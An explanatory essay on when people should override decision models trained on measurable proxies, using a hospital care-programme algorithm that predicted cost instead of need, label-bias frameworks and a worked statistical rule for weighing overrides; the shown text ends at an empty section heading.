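# Overriding algorithms that optimise a measurable proxy for a goal nobody can measure

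## The goal, the proxy and the power to override

Organisations use statistical models to help decide which patients get extra care, which defendants go home before trial and which applicants get a loan. These models learn from records of past cases, so they can learn to predict only what was recorded, and the thing that matters often wasn't. A hospital's files show what a patient's treatment cost, for example, but not how badly the patient needed it. Developers therefore train the model to predict the closest thing the files contain. A doctor, judge or loan officer who understands the purpose of the decision can usually override the model. Overriding it sometimes leads to better decisions than following its advice would, but often to worse ones.

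Large American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex health problems the attention of dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so the systems ration them, and many use a commercial model to do it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used model. It turns a year of a patient's insurance claims (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications, costs) into a risk score. At the hospital in the study, a patient who scores above the 97th percentile goes forward for enrolment automatically. For a patient above the 55th, the primary care doctor receives some background from the records and considers whether the programme would help.

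The programme is meant to reach the people in greatest need, but the score forecasts how much each patient's care will cost next year.

The *true goal* is what the decision is meant to achieve, which no available dataset records directly. Here, it is getting help to those who need it most. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the model predicts or maximises instead, in this case next year's medical cost. A *label* is the recorded value of the proxy for one past case, such as the $7,000 that one patient's care cost in a particular year. The model learns from many thousands of labels. Its *recommendation* is to put patients forward in order of predicted cost, highest first. An *override* is a decision that differs from the recommendation, such as when a doctor puts forward a patient at the 60th percentile of predicted cost and passes over one at the 90th.

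*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists examples of the same structure in other fields. A model meant to assess the risk of reoffending predicts rearrest, one meant to judge creditworthiness predicts loan default, and one meant to find good workers predicts supervisors' reviews.

The developers had good reasons to choose cost as the proxy. Sicker people need and receive more care on average, insurers record every bill, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Health has no single precise measure that they could have used instead. Even need is a proxy, because health systems ultimately want to find the patients who would benefit most. They assume that these are the neediest, since estimating the benefit to each patient is much harder. But cost systematically understated Black patients' needs because health systems had spent less on their care, so Black patients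 were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

### Why a person disagrees with a model

The doctor who prefers the patient at the 60th percentile could have any of three quite different reasons, and the hospital's records will show the same override for each.

The doctor may have *case information*, facts about this particular patient that the model lacks. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the standard example from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly lower the forecast to nearly zero, although the table still gives 90%.

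Meehl accepted that people can notice such things, but he insisted on counting how often they were right when they did. Over a hundred Fridays, the table's rule, "always predict the cinema", is right about 90 times. A friend who follows the rule but departs from it on ten Fridays because of an uninformative hunch will get 81 of the other ninety right and only one of the ten, for a total of 82. A friend who departs from it only on seeing a plaster cast will beat 90. Both friends feel that they have spotted an exception. Seventy years of such contests have mostly favoured the formula, which suggests that people override it on uninformative hunches much more often than on evidence like a plaster cast.

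The doctor may instead have *knowledge of the goal*, an understanding of what counts as a good outcome and how much each part of it matters. Suppose a patient has diabetes, high blood pressure and very few appointments. From these facts in the claims, the model forecasts a low bill. The doctor has only the same facts and agrees with the forecast, but takes a low bill for someone this ill to mean that the patient is going without care, which is a reason to offer the programme. The doctor's objection is to ranking people by cost. Untreated need, which never produces a bill, is an *omitted payoff*, a part of the true goal that the proxy leaves out.

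The doctor may also be wrong, or may want something other than what the programme is for. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) models the first case, an honest mistake. Alice is choosing among three routes that a maps application offers. She has a true order of preference, but with probability 0.1 she puts the second-best route first, perhaps because she has imperfect information about how each will turn out. She is "noisy", in the paper's term, so some of her departures from the application's ranking will be mistakes.

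Private preference is a more troubling reason to override. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) describes competency hearings for elderly and disabled people in Broward County, Florida. The court appointed three experts to examine each person. A psychiatrist earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. Of 598 proceedings that began and ended in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Kerr plainly thinks the fees explain the verdicts. The count alone can't establish that, because it doesn't show how many of the people really were incapacitated, and families may bring mostly clear cases. Even so, paying the checker more for one finding than for the other would be a bad way to design a check on a model.

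In practice the reasons are mixed, and the person overriding the algorithm may not know which one led to the decision. A doctor can sincerely believe that a patient needs the programme but be swayed mainly because the patient asks for things more forcefully than others do.

### What more data can and cannot fix

It matters which reason lies behind an override because the remedies differ. Guerdan and colleagues keep apart the context that only the person sees and the gap between the outcome of interest and its recorded stand-in, and a little notation in the same spirit makes the point exact. Write N for a patient's need and C for next year's cost, and pretend for the moment that both sit on one common scale. Let X be the records that the model reads and Z the case information that only the doctor has. A model that has learned its task perfectly forecasts E(C | X), the average cost among patients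 whose records look like X. The doctor is trying to estimate E(N | X, Z), the average need among patients with those records and those extra facts, and misses it by some error e. The difference between the two then splits into three parts:

doctor's estimate − model's forecast = [E(C | X, Z) − E(C | X)] + [E(N | X, Z) − E(C | X, Z)] + e

The first bracket is case information, such as the broken leg. If the hospital starts recording Z and feeds it to the model, this bracket shrinks to zero and the doctor loses that advantage. The facts a model lacks are not fixed, so an advantage based on case information tends to shrink as record-keeping improves. Recht notes that Meehl, looking back in 1986, described machines that could barely recognise printed characters, whereas language models now process detailed electronic health records.

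The second bracket is the gap between need and cost. A different label can narrow it, but neither kind of extra data can. Ten times as many patients would bring the model closer to the true average cost, and more facts about each patient would sharpen its forecast of that patient's cost, but it would still be forecasting cost. In their own case, Obermeyer and colleagues go as far as to say that a model that predicts cost accurately is bound to be biased about health, because Black patients generate lower costs at the same level of illness. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026) makes the same distinction for diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Such a system can estimate its proxy accurately and optimise it successfully, yet still miss what the user wants.

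More data can even make the ranking worse. Suppose the doctor knows that a patient lives far from the clinic and has no car. The hospital could easily record this case information. People who struggle to reach a clinic run up smaller bills for the same illness, so a cost model given this information would lower its forecast and move the patient down the ranking. That would make the forecast more accurate but take the decision further from the goal. A doctor who understands what the programme is for would use the same fact to move the patient up.

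This also limits how reassuring the formulas' good record is. Recht explains that record by arguing that formulas win almost by definition when the outcome is one of a few recorded possibilities and forecasters are judged on their average score. Among people with identical records, the forecast with the best average score depends only on how often the outcome occurred, and statistical rules find such rates. The argument is good, provided the future resembles the past, but it applies to whatever outcome the judge has chosen to score. If that outcome is cost, the argument gives no reason to think the formula is also better at predicting need.

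Worse, this kind of scoring counts a correct override as a mistake. The diabetic patient whom the doctor enrols goes on to have a low bill, as the model forecast, so an evaluator who checks decisions against bills will mark the doctor down. Guerdan and colleagues observe that research on people working with models typically checks decisions against the available labels. They reviewed past experiments in the field and found that only a small fraction examined any aspect of the gap between labels and what people care about.

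### Where the worry came from

The general worry is older than machine learning and is usually credited to two publications from 1975. One is the original version of Kerr's article. Kerr argues that organisations regularly reward one behaviour while hoping for another, partly because managers are fascinated by "objective" criteria. They look for simple, quantifiable standards, and except in very predictable work, the standard displaces the goal. One insurance company in the article tracked the accuracy of its claims payments by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because customers complained about underpayments but not about overpayments.

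The other source is the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank had found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates, and used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on lending. The relationship broke down within a couple of years. Similar ones were failing in other developed countries, almost always worst for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated the law more generally (McIntyre, 2000), and most people now know it in that form, that a measure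 which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* cites Kerr and Goodhart together for it, and adds everyday proxies such as test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research.

*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) adapts Kerr's title to make the link to predictive models explicit. In Kerr's and Goodhart's examples, though, the trouble arose because clerks and banks changed their behaviour in response to a measure or a policy. In the hospital, the gap between cost and need was already in the data when the developers chose the label. It didn't depend on anyone's response, and patients don't run up bills to get into the programme.

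### When knowing the goal is enough

So the model usually knows more about the proxy, and the person may know more about the goal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) illustrates the trade-off between these advantages with a toy problem. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get 0. On her own she opens it, for an average of 2. Bob knows more because he has seen one of the two values that are *not* in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would leave the box shut if he had seen the 8, since −5 and 3 average −1, and open it otherwise. Letting him choose would then raise her average to 2.33.

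But Bob's payoff differs from Alice's by a constant, which is +4 half the time and −3 the other half. With +4 he opens every box, so his extra knowledge doesn't help her. With −3 he leaves the box shut even when −5 and 8 are the remaining possibilities, a gamble worth 1.5 to her. On balance Alice should keep the decision. If the constants were smaller than 1 in either direction, Bob would still want something slightly different from what Alice wants, but he would open the box or leave it shut exactly as she would wish, so she should let him decide.

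Alice is in the doctor's position and Bob is in the model's. A proxy can differ from the goal without doing harm if the error is too small to change any choice. When the error does change choices, the person still has to find those cases without losing the gain to noise, hunches or private preference. The doctors in the hospital study knew the goal and the patient's background and had the authority to act, but they corrected only a small part of the model's bias, so understanding the goal was evidently not enough there. When does knowing the goal make a person's override better than the model's choice?

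## Finding where the proxy and the goal come apart

An override can correct for a bad proxy only if somebody knows where the proxy differs from the goal. Accuracy figures don't show this, since they only measure agreement with the labels. The search should start with how the labels were produced.

### How a label comes into being

Guerdan and colleagues draw this history as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. A measurement step links the true goal, which they call the target, to the proxy. In the hospital, that step was the assumption that next year's cost could stand for need. The diagram also includes the model's records, people's case information and the decision, since a decision can change the outcome that later enters the records.

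Building a model takes two steps: measurement, which means choosing a label to stand for the target, and prediction, which means forecasting that label. Only prediction is easy to test. Developers can hold back some past cases, have the model predict their labels and count the errors. They can't test measurement this way because the held-back cases don't record the target either. Often nobody writes the measurement step down. A team that trains a model on rearrests to predict reoffending is treating rearrest as a measure of reoffending, whether or not anyone on the team believes it is a good one.

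Guerdan and colleagues name five ways a label can mislead. The most general is *outcome measurement error*, a systematic difference between the target and the proxy. For example, where police arrest Black and White people at different rates for marijuana offences, two people who behave identically can get different labels. Purely random errors average out over many cases, so the model can still learn the target, but errors that vary with the kind of person don't. Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, points out that a label can be correct on average across all patients but too low for Black patients and too high for White ones.

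The other four problems arise only when past decisions affected the outcomes. One is *intervention effects*. Suppose a college wants to find the students who will fail without tutoring. Some of the weakest students in its records passed because they had a tutor, so a model trained on passes and failures will rate similar students as low risk. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models trained this way underestimate the risk for high-risk people who would respond best to help.

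With *selective labels*, the outcome is recorded only for people who received a particular decision. Courts, for example, see rearrests only among people they release. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the same problem in predicting heart attacks, where the outcome is known only for patients whom doctors choose to test. *Selection bias* means that the people with recorded outcomes differ systematically from those without. Judges don't release people at random, so the groups they have usually detained are scarce in the data, and models that predict rearrest perform worse on them.

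The last problem is *confounding*, in which something outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. A judge might release a defendant because a supportive family has turned up in court, and the same family may keep the defendant out of trouble afterwards. If the judge detained other defendants whose records look the same, the model will predict that they would have done as well as the released ones, and adjusting for recorded facts can't correct the error. This complicates the argument for letting people act on case information. Someone estimating the sale price of a house simply benefits from a fact that only they can see, but in court such facts have also distorted the labels.

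All five problems concern how well a label measures a single target. A decision may have other aims, such as protecting a defendant's liberty, and those remain omitted payoffs even if the label measures its target perfectly.

Of the 72 experiments in Guerdan and colleagues' review, 66 treated the label as the truth, gave people no facts that the model lacked and left no way for a decision to change the outcome. Those assumptions are fairly harmless when people are estimating how many jelly beans they see, as in one of the experiments, but much less safe in a courtroom. Of the remaining six, two studied case information, two omitted payoffs, one measurement error and one selection bias. None manipulated intervention effects or combined several problems. As of 2023, then, no experiment had separated justified doubt about a model that optimises a poor proxy from mere dislike of algorithms.

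### What the hospital's data showed

Companies usually don't disclose models like the hospital's, so outsiders can seldom see both what a model predicts and what it misses. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later records. Their sample covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. It contained about 100,000 patient-years, each with a risk score. The researchers compared each score with the patient's actual costs and health in the year it was meant to forecast. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, but also used laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

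The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found little wrong.

Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment becomes automatic, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

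Differences in spending explain how both results can hold. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Less was spent on their inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and more on their emergency visits and dialysis. The manufacturer had left race out of the inputs, but this couldn't solve the problem because the error was in the label.

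To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. They trained all three in the same way, again without using race. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

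| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, but none does badly on the others, so a developer comparing only those columns could reasonably pick any of the three. However, the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

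The larger figure in the paper's abstract, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, though it is easy to mistake for the effect of a new label. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on how ill people turned out to be, information that isn't available when a model computes the scores.

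The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its own national data. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

That is a large gain from changing one variable, but the test favoured the new label because the results were judged by a measure of health, and the label was partly a measure of health too. The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. It depends on diagnoses, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor receives few of them. If Black patients had less access to care, the count may also understate their illness, and the real gap in need could be wider than the measured one.

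The data also show how doctors used their power to override the algorithm. About 1.3% of patient-years led to enrolment in the programme, and 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the actual enrolment rate for each score, would have made that figure 18.3%. The difference is about 12 people in 1,300 and could easily be chance (P = 0.83 in the paper's own test). The patients the doctors chose had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% under random selection.

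Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions among those with similar scores. That group would have been 26.9% Black and would have accounted for 6.4% of active chronic conditions, nearly twice the doctors' share. Doctors could therefore have made many useful overrides with data the hospital already held. The simulation is somewhat unfair to them because it ignores most of the eligibility rules and practical obstacles that shaped real enrolment, and because a doctor may sensibly prefer a patient who will benefit over one who is sicker.

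### When the label records behaviour

The hospital's label was a sum of money. Many other labels record something a person did, such as clicking on a post or writing a diagnosis, when the developers want to know what that person prefers or believes. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) call this an *inversion problem*. The goal concerns a mental state that the data don't directly measure, so developers have to infer it from behaviour. The paper compares this to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to return to a submarine. Converting that time into a distance requires physics, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Developers similarly need psychology to infer preferences from clicks, however many clicks they collect.

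Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that reorders food according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos always disappear, the pantry starts ordering large bags, and then more of them. It predicts the owner's eating very well but leaves the owner worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit that found something similar in Facebook's newsfeed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends systematically lower for White users, and posts by White friends lower for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. But when the researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, the users valued posts from both groups about equally.

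The proposed explanation is that people scroll almost automatically, and automatic behaviour favours one's own group. Facebook's friend suggestions, which draw on more deliberate choices, didn't show the same pattern. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the two systems differ in other ways. But time pressure also appeared to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment.

Models that imitate experts have the same problem. Developers who want a model to read X-rays usually train it on radiologists' diagnoses, because they rarely have an independent record of what was wrong with each patient. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, yet Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no model automating medical judgements that accounted for fatigue. Radiologists may also feel that a positive X-ray is due after several clear ones in a row. A model trained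 on their diagnoses learns their mistakes along with their skill, and it will score better for repeating those mistakes if it is tested against other diagnoses.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the direct evidence of harm is weaker in medicine than in social media. Their best medical example is knee pain, where clinicians miss physical problems more often in Black and low-income patients. A model trained to match the clinicians' judgements would miss those problems too.

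A model trained on thousands of readings averages out one-off slips, so when a radiologist is tired, the model's output may be closer to the radiologist's considered opinion than the radiologist's own reading is. But the model will still repeat errors that most radiologists share. Radiologists therefore have a good reason to overrule it when they have learned to avoid one of those shared errors, but not when they are merely tired.

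Developers can sometimes partly infer from behaviour how satisfied users are. People click on some posts almost by reflex but put more thought into reading an article to the end, so material that does well only on clicks deserves suspicion. Developers can also survey a small group to learn how behaviour relates to satisfaction for different kinds of users and content, then use that pattern to estimate the satisfaction of people they didn't survey.

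Surveys have faults too, because people often can't explain what they like. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues note that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. The watch list may not show what these users truly prefer. Morewedge and colleagues advise against replacing behaviour entirely with stated preferences, and suggest comparing the two to see where they diverge.

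### A procedure for finding the gap

Someone deciding whether to allow overrides can look for the gap between the proxy and the goal in four steps, using past data and help from people who know the work.

The first step is to write down everything the decision is meant to achieve. The Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises doing this before working with the data. Otherwise, the available columns will shape the answer. For the care programme, the list might include how ill the patient is, what care they lack, which emergencies better care could prevent, how much they would gain from a nurse's attention, and how much money the programme would save. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) takes the idea further by building a model's inputs from criteria that experts define.

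The list will leave out whatever everybody takes for granted. It also doesn't settle how much each item matters, so two doctors could agree on every line and still choose different patients. An organisation may also have aims it would rather not write down. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that decision-makers sometimes put private benefits ahead of the public's interests, and that errors that fall unevenly across outcomes or groups can be a sign of this.

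The next step is to mark whether each item on the list enters the label fully, partly or not at all. The five problems in the causal framework are useful prompts for this. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives an example from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The department wanted to detect welfare fraud, but its label was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so honest mistakes counted too.

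For this stage, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which you imagine that the model predicts its label perfectly and consider what would still worry you. A judge with perfect forecasts of rearrest would still have to weigh the defendant's liberty, and still wouldn't know about crimes that led to no arrest. The test is weak because it depends on imagination and gives no sense of scale. A careful team at the hospital might well have noticed that cost leaves out untreated need without guessing how large the gap was or whom it affected most.

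Training a second model on a different label and comparing the rankings gives a sense of how large the gap between proxy and goal is. Guerdan and colleagues describe a similar method, *outcome cross-validation*, in which developers train a model on one proxy and check its predictions against other outcomes that experts consider reasonable. The comparison should cover who ends up in the top group as well as how accurate the models are, since in the hospital there was little sign of the problem in the accuracy figures. Agreement between two labels is weak reassurance if they share a flaw. For example, medical costs and recorded diagnoses both depend on the patient reaching a doctor, and rearrests for violent and non-violent offences both depend on whom the police arrest.

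Coston's paper adds a formal test for the worry that a model is really predicting something it shouldn't, such as race. The evaluator first recalibrates the scores to each outcome, so that a difference in how common the outcomes are doesn't distort the comparison. The evaluator then measures the average prediction error, or loss L, for the forbidden outcome and for each acceptable proxy. The model should satisfy

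E[L(forbidden outcome)] > E[L(acceptable proxy j)] for every j.

In an admissions example, the test established this for gender but not for race. A failure to establish it is inconclusive, because the test can miss a real difference. Passing isn't conclusive either. The hospital's model predicts cost well and was never meant to predict race, so it would probably have passed if the evaluator had accepted cost as a proxy, but it would still have been wrong about need.

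The final step is to have people who know the work read the files of the cases that the two models rank most differently. Suppose a patient is at the 60th percentile for predicted cost and the 98th for predicted chronic conditions. The patient may be going without care, like the diabetic patient with very few appointments. The patient's many conditions may also be mild and well controlled, in which case predicted cost was the better guide. Or a clerk may have entered the wrong codes. Data errors are more common among extreme disagreements, so the readers should look at some ordinary cases as well, preferably without knowing which model ranked each patient higher.

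Even a careful reading of the cases where the two models disagree will miss the people whom both rank low. These include anyone so cut off from medical care that their files contain neither bills nor diagnoses. To find them, the hospital would have to take a random sample from the bottom of both rankings and ask those people how they are.

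## Working out when an override pays

Suppose a doctor has one place left in a care programme and two patients to choose from. The model ranks one higher, and the doctor leans towards the other. An audit can show that the model's ranking leaves out something important, but that doesn't settle which patient the doctor should choose. The answer depends on how large the gap is between the model's scores for the two patients and how well the doctor can judge what the proxy omits. A little algebra shows how to weigh one against the other.

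### A rule for one decision

The model's choice is A and the doctor's alternative is B. A scores d points higher than B on the proxy. The omitted payoff favours B by u points on the same scale, so B is the better choice whenever u is greater than d. The doctor can't see u, but has an impression of it, s, which equals u plus some error.

Suppose that over many such choices u follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_u, so that the omitted payoff favours the model's choice as often as the alternative. Suppose too that the doctor's errors are normal, average zero, have standard deviation σ_e and are unrelated to u. The best estimate of u is then k·s, where

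k = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²)

and the doctor should override only if k·s is greater than d.

The fraction k is the share of the variation in the doctor's impressions that comes from real differences between cases. If σ_u and σ_e are both 10, k is one half. A doctor who feels that B's untreated illness is worth 12 points should then count it as 6. That is enough to override a lead of 2 but not a lead of 8, which the unadjusted 12 points would have overridden.

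The doctor's impressions need halving even though their errors average out to zero, because the doctor acts only on impressions big enough to change the decision, and an impression is more likely to be big when the error happens to favour B. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on their result, quotes figures for options that are all worth zero. The best-looking of three will seem worth about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and the best-looking of thirty about two. So a doctor with σ_e = 10 who searches thirty unremarkable patients for an exception will typically find one who seems to deserve 20 extra points.

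Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the options really vary before choosing one. Multiplying s by k does this.

### What the right to override is worth

A doctor who can't override gets A every time. One who can, and who follows the rule, gains k·s − d on average where that is positive, and nothing elsewhere. Across cases, k·s follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ = σ_u√k, so the right to override is worth, per case,

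τφ(d/τ) − dΦ(−d/τ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The first term is the omitted payoff that the overrides bring in, and the second is what they give up on the proxy. Φ(−d/τ) is also the share of cases in which the doctor should override.

An overconfident doctor, who trusts the raw impression, overrides whenever s is greater than d. That policy is worth kσ_sφ(d/σ_s) − dΦ(−d/σ_s), where σ_s = √(σ_u² + σ_e²) is the standard deviation of the impressions. This value can be negative. The table compares the two policies when σ_u and σ_e are both 10.

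| A's lead, d | Overrides, using k·s | Value per case | Overrides, trusting s | Value per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 2.82 | 50% | 2.82 |
| 2 | 39% | 1.93 | 44% | 1.91 |
| 5 | 24% | 1.00 | 36% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.25 | 24% | −0.20 |
| 15 | 2% | 0.04 | 14% | −0.56 |

Knowledge of the goal helps most when the model's lead is small. The right to override is worth about 45 times as much at a lead of 2 as at a lead of 15. Even a doctor who saw u perfectly would gain 3.07 per case at a lead of 2 but only 0.29 at a lead of 15, because the omitted payoff is rarely large enough to outweigh a lead of 15.

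Overconfidence does the reverse. At a lead of 2 it costs almost nothing, since the extra overrides are close calls that hardly matter either way. At a lead of 15 the overconfident doctor overrides about eight times as often as the rule allows. On each of those overrides the doctor expects to gain 7.3 points, and on average loses 3.9. With these numbers, an overconfident doctor does more harm than good at any lead above about 8.7. (The damage is greatest at a lead of about 17 and then shrinks, because even a raw impression seldom beats a very large lead.)

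An organisation that can't teach its staff to discount their impressions could therefore let them override freely when the model's lead is small and ask for a second opinion when it is large. If impressions are this noisy, this policy loses very little.

### Where the numbers come from

The doctor doesn't know σ_u or σ_e. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* complained that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and the same problem arises here. A fairly easy way to estimate k is to have two doctors judge the same cases without consulting each other. If their errors are independent and about the same size, the correlation between their impressions equals k. If the doctors trained together and share a blind spot, the correlation will be too high, so in practice this method gives an upper limit on k.

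The same arithmetic shows where a second opinion is worth getting. Averaging two independent impressions halves the variance of the error and raises k from one half to two thirds. The value of the right to override then rises from 1.93 to 2.35 at a lead of 2, and from 0.04 to 0.11 at a lead of 15. The second doctor should therefore look at the close calls if the aim is to improve the average decision, but at the large leads if it is to restrain an overconfident colleague.

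The rule also needs u in the same units as d, so the doctor has to judge how many dollars of predicted cost a given amount of untreated illness should outweigh. If a doctor estimates the illness sensibly but gives it twice the weight that the organisation would, that doctor overrides when 2k·s is greater than d. With k at one half, this is the same as trusting the raw impression, so the last column of the table applies to this doctor too. An organisation that sees too many overrides at large leads can't tell from the overrides alone whether its staff are overconfident or disagree with it about what matters.

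People may also gain or lose something personally by overriding. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who classifies items and accepts an AI system's answer when confidence in their own answer falls below a cutoff. If the worker is penalised for relying on the system, the cutoff falls and they keep some answers that the system would have improved. If they are rewarded for relying on it, the cutoff rises and they give up some answers that were better than the system's. In the doctor's case, a private benefit of b points from overriding lowers the bar from d to d − b. With b = 3 and a lead of 5, the value of the right to override falls from 1.00 to 0.77. The loss is modest because a small bias only affects cases near the bar.

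The right amount of deference changes from case to case, which may be the hardest part to follow. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people often blend their own judgement with an algorithm's recommendation, relying on the algorithm too much when their own insight is more valuable and too little when their insight is less valuable. A person who always averages the two would make both mistakes.

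### When the assumptions fail

The mean of u may not be zero. In the hospital audit, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores, so for some pairs of patients the omitted payoff favours B before the doctor has noticed anything. If the average advantage to B is μ, the best estimate of u becomes μ + k(s − μ). With μ = 6 and k = ½, a doctor whose own impression is zero should still credit B with 3 points, and should override a lead of 2. An average gap like this should be built into the model if possible, since doctors would otherwise have to correct for it in every case.

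The rule also assumes that the size of A's lead is unrelated to u. In the hospital the two are probably related. A patient who can't get to appointments has low predicted costs, which widen A's lead, and untreated illness, which raises u. Suppose leads and omitted payoffs each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.5. Each point of lead then comes with an average of half a point of omitted payoff for B, so a lead of 15 is worth only 7.5 on average. At that lead, the doctor should now override if s is above 25, instead of 30 under the simple rule, and the right to override is worth 0.25 instead of 0.04. At a lead of 2, its value falls slightly, from 1.93 to 1.80, because some of what the doctor knows about u can already be inferred from the lead.

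The correlation can also be negative, for example if the patients with the biggest bills also suffer most in ways that bills don't capture. With a correlation of −0.5, a lead of 15 is worth 22.5, and the doctor should let the algorithm's choice stand unless s is above 45, which almost never happens.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, derive a general formula for what a point of proxy is worth. They write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and treat both as normal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. When the proxy reaches a high value m, the goal averages about

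m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

In the choice between A and B, the proxy is A's lead d, the goal is A's true advantage d − u, and the discrepancy is u. Suppose the goal has variance a = 300, the discrepancy has variance b = 100, and their covariance is c. If the two are independent, each extra point of lead raises A's expected true advantage by 0.75 points. At c = 100 the increase is 0.67 points, because the discrepancy makes up more of any high score. The increase is exactly one point only at c = −100, and at c = −150 it is 1.5 points.

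The simple rule takes the model's lead at face value, which assumes that the discrepancy u is unrelated to the *proxy*. Assuming that u is unrelated to the *goal* is at least as natural, and anyone who believes that should discount the model's lead before comparing it with anything. The discrepancy can also grow as a model searches harder for high scores, which is another reason to be cautious about very large leads.

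The assumption of a normal distribution matters most. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often it is extreme. The value of overriding also depends on this tail. Suppose the omitted payoff is exactly zero in 98% of cases, favours B by 71 points in 1% and favours A by 71 in the other 1%. Its standard deviation is still about 10, and the doctor's errors are unchanged.

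The doctor should no longer multiply every impression by k. An impression of 20 points is almost certainly an error and should count for nearly nothing, whereas the old rule would have counted it as 10. An impression of 60 is almost certainly a real exception, so the doctor should count it as about 71, not 30. The right to override is worth about 0.69 per case when the model's lead is 2 and 0.56 when it is 15. The value barely depends on the lead because a real exception outweighs either lead.

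Meehl's broken leg resembles the case where omitted payoffs are rare and huge, and the advice about large leads changes in that case. A rule against overriding large leads would lose almost nothing if omitted payoffs were normally distributed, but it would lose most of the benefit of overriding if they were rare and huge. An organisation needs to know which kind of omitted payoff it has before it restricts overrides. It can't tell from past averages, since the two examples have the same mean and standard deviation.

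### When overrides are scarce

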